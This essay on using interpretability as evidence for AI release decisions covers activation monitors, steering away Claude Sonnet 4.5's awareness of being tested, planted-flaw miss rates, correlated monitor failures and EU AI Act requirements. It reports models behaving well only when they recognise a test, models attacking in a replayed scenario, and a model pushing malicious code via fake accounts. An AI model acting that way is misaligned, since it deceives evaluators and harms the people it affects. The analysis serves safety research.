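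Reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective, however. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings strengthen the case for monitors that read a model's activations, but they don't show that such monitors are accurate enough. A simple probe may also work better than a sparse autoencoder, as Google DeepMind found when detecting harmful prompts.

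### Clearing a model for release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount, Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that was associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, a technique called *steering*, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering at this task.

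The internal evidence was clearly useful here because it showed that a perfect score was misleading. The 8% figure is less certain. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because disturbing a model's internal values might itself make it behave worse. Subtracting random directions of the same size would measure how much the disturbance alone contributes.

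A similar intervention might help resolve a newer dispute. Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked less often in AISI's replayed scenario, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the drop in attacks. If the newer models still rarely attacked after researchers suppressed that awareness, better training would be the more likely explanation.

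In both examples, researchers use internal evidence to look for a problem, but using it to rule one out is much harder. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". For example, a sparse autoencoder may lack a deception latent only because of the random seed used to train it.

A negative result is informative only if researchers know how often their method misses a danger that is present. They could estimate this by planting flaws in many models and counting how many the method finds. If it found all of 30 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 detections without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues are wary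 of deliberately constructed models because those models' quirks may not carry over to real ones.

Outside reviewers often have little evidence they can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument makes sense, but they can't rerun the experiments behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

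On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. The company needs much weaker evidence to wait than to release, because it can end a pause later.

### Combining weak evidence

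One answer to these doubts is that no single method has to be reliable. Nanda, Engels and colleagues list "decorrelated evidence" among the advantages of interpretability. Behavioural and internal tests may fail for different reasons, so one may detect a dangerous model that the other misses.

The benefit depends on how good the second test is and whether its failures really are independent. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, behavioural tests miss 30% of the dangerous ones, and no test ever flags a safe model. If a share $m$ of dangerous models passes every test, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is

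$$\frac{0.1\,m}{0.1\,m+0.9}$$

| Internal test added | Dangerous models that pass everything | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.2% |
| Misses 90%, independently | 27% | 2.9% |
| Misses 40%, independently | 12% | 1.3% |
| Misses 40%, including all those that behavioural tests miss | 30% | 3.2% |

A very weak internal test barely changes the result. A better one cuts the risk by more than half if its failures are independent of the behavioural tests' failures, but doesn't reduce it if it catches only what those tests already catch. In that case it may do harm, because a committee that sees two passes will probably feel safer than one that sees only one.

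Tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its internal values can fail together in several ways. If a model misbehaves only in a rare situation that nobody tests, both its behaviour and its internal values may look normal. The tools can also make the same mistakes. Companies use language models to review transcripts, and the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the model under investigation. If both misread the same kind of plan as harmless, their agreement is weak evidence that it is. For the same reason, checking an interpretability technique by changing the prompt is more informative than checking it with another technique that uses the same internal values.

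No one seems to have measured how often behavioural and internal tests miss the same problems. Researchers could measure this with planted flaws by recording which tests miss each flaw, instead of reporting a separate success rate for each test. Without that information, multiplying the two miss rates gives the most optimistic plausible estimate of how often both miss a problem.

A weak internal signal can still be useful as a lead. If it prompts an auditor to run a behavioural test that nobody had thought of, and the model fails, that failure is evidence even if the signal was right for the wrong reasons.

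### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to prepare technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant provisions from the version in force after the EU amended the act in 2026. Providers must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV, point 2(b)) and assess which technical measures are needed "to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" (point 2(e)).

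Neither phrase mentions neurons or circuits, or requires any particular method. A provider could reasonably describe a system's general logic by explaining what it predicts, from which information and with what kind of model. Helping people interpret the outputs might take only clear instructions and a reliable measure of confidence. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for such documents, but the quoted wording doesn't require it.

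Article 86(1) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A rejected loan applicant might need to know that a low score decided the outcome and that a short credit history lowered the score. The applicant doesn't need to know which neurons were involved. But a lender might use one attribution method to identify credit history as a factor when another method might have picked out the applicant's income. The requirement that explanations be "clear and meaningful" doesn't determine which method to use.

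If a company chooses to include circuit evidence, the stability of that evidence becomes a legal problem. In Mahale's grid of analyses, the statement about GPT-2 Small changed in 73.2% of comparisons. Mahale also tested statements written for people affected by a decision. Even the simplest version, which allowed only two statements, gave the more common one just 73% of the time, below Mahale's proposed minimum of 80%. These results are a good reason for a regulator to ask how many other analyses the company tried and whether they agreed, although the 80% minimum isn't in the act and nobody would use GPT-2 Small to approve loans.

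### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now favour "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a safety problem and measure progress on a *proxy task*, a test they can run today that should track the real goal. They try simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

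They give two broad reasons for the change. Rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities, and the field had produced useful partial results while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. They also regret spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders rebuilt a model's internal values. In hindsight, they couldn't tell what a lower reconstruction error meant for anyone trying to use an autoencoder. They still consider autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

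The change also affects which replications will matter. Nanda, Engels and colleagues exclude toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small from the settings they consider robustly useful, because findings there may not generalise. Much of the most careful retesting used such models, including the work on card-shuffling networks and on the indirect-object circuit.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it had also shifted over the past year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

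Lindsey puts more weight on new demand than on disappointment with earlier methods. Models have done harmful things, the company has to explain them, and the models' written reasoning may become harder to rely on. Both laboratories now judge their research mainly by its use in safety work. But urgency doesn't make the methods more accurate, and a team under pressure to explain an incident within weeks may have less time to test rival explanations.

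Critics worry that the new approach gives up too much. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their work would change the world. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do. They think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging methods by whether they beat simple baselines will select those that improve a score instead of those that produce understanding.

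Test scores often matter most in deciding whether to release a model, provided the tests resemble real use. Understanding how the model works matters more when it will face conditions unlike those in any available test, but explanations are also hardest to check in those cases.

### The dispute over what interpretability can do

In April 2025 Amodei published an essay arguing that interpretability was in a race with the growing power of AI models and needed more attention. He hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI that could reveal a model's problems. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field should receive fewer resources and that planners should assume it won't succeed.

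Their main argument is that explaining an advanced model means compressing terabytes of weights into something a person can follow, perhaps a paragraph. Anything that short has to leave out rare cases, which are often where the danger is. They also list methods that first excited researchers and later disappointed them. For example, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

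The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that a person could hold a complete explanation of a model in mind, but weaker reason to doubt that interpretability can answer narrow questions. Anthropic didn't need to summarise all of Sonnet 4.5's weights to find that the model was recognising its tests. The claim that returns had been "roughly nonexistent" also predates the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But a narrow answer covers only the question someone thought to ask, so rare cases remain a problem.

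Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models' internals through *representation engineering*, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons without first explaining each part. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was much closer to this than to tracing a circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore disagree with Amodei partly about which internal methods to fund. The methods they prefer need the same controls, because Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a direction can have the expected effect on a model even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

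Nanda has moved closer to their view on full understanding. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. But in a post that Henry quotes, Nanda argues that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment.

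Other researchers think interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right, used to trace unwanted behaviour to its cause, catch models that reach correct answers by faulty means, and predict failures. They argue that its claims would first have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Prediction is the hardest of these standards to meet by chance. A release committee would have good reason to consider interpretability findings if researchers used them to say in advance which untested prompts would make a model misbehave, and were right more often than someone who had studied only the model's behaviour.

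Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims along five dimensions. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding of a model as one of the field's risks. A wrong explanation can make readers less cautious, particularly if it comes with a clear diagram and a high faithfulness score. Researchers could measure this effect by giving reviewers the same file on a model with a planted flaw, with and without the interpretability evidence, and comparing how often they approve the model's release.
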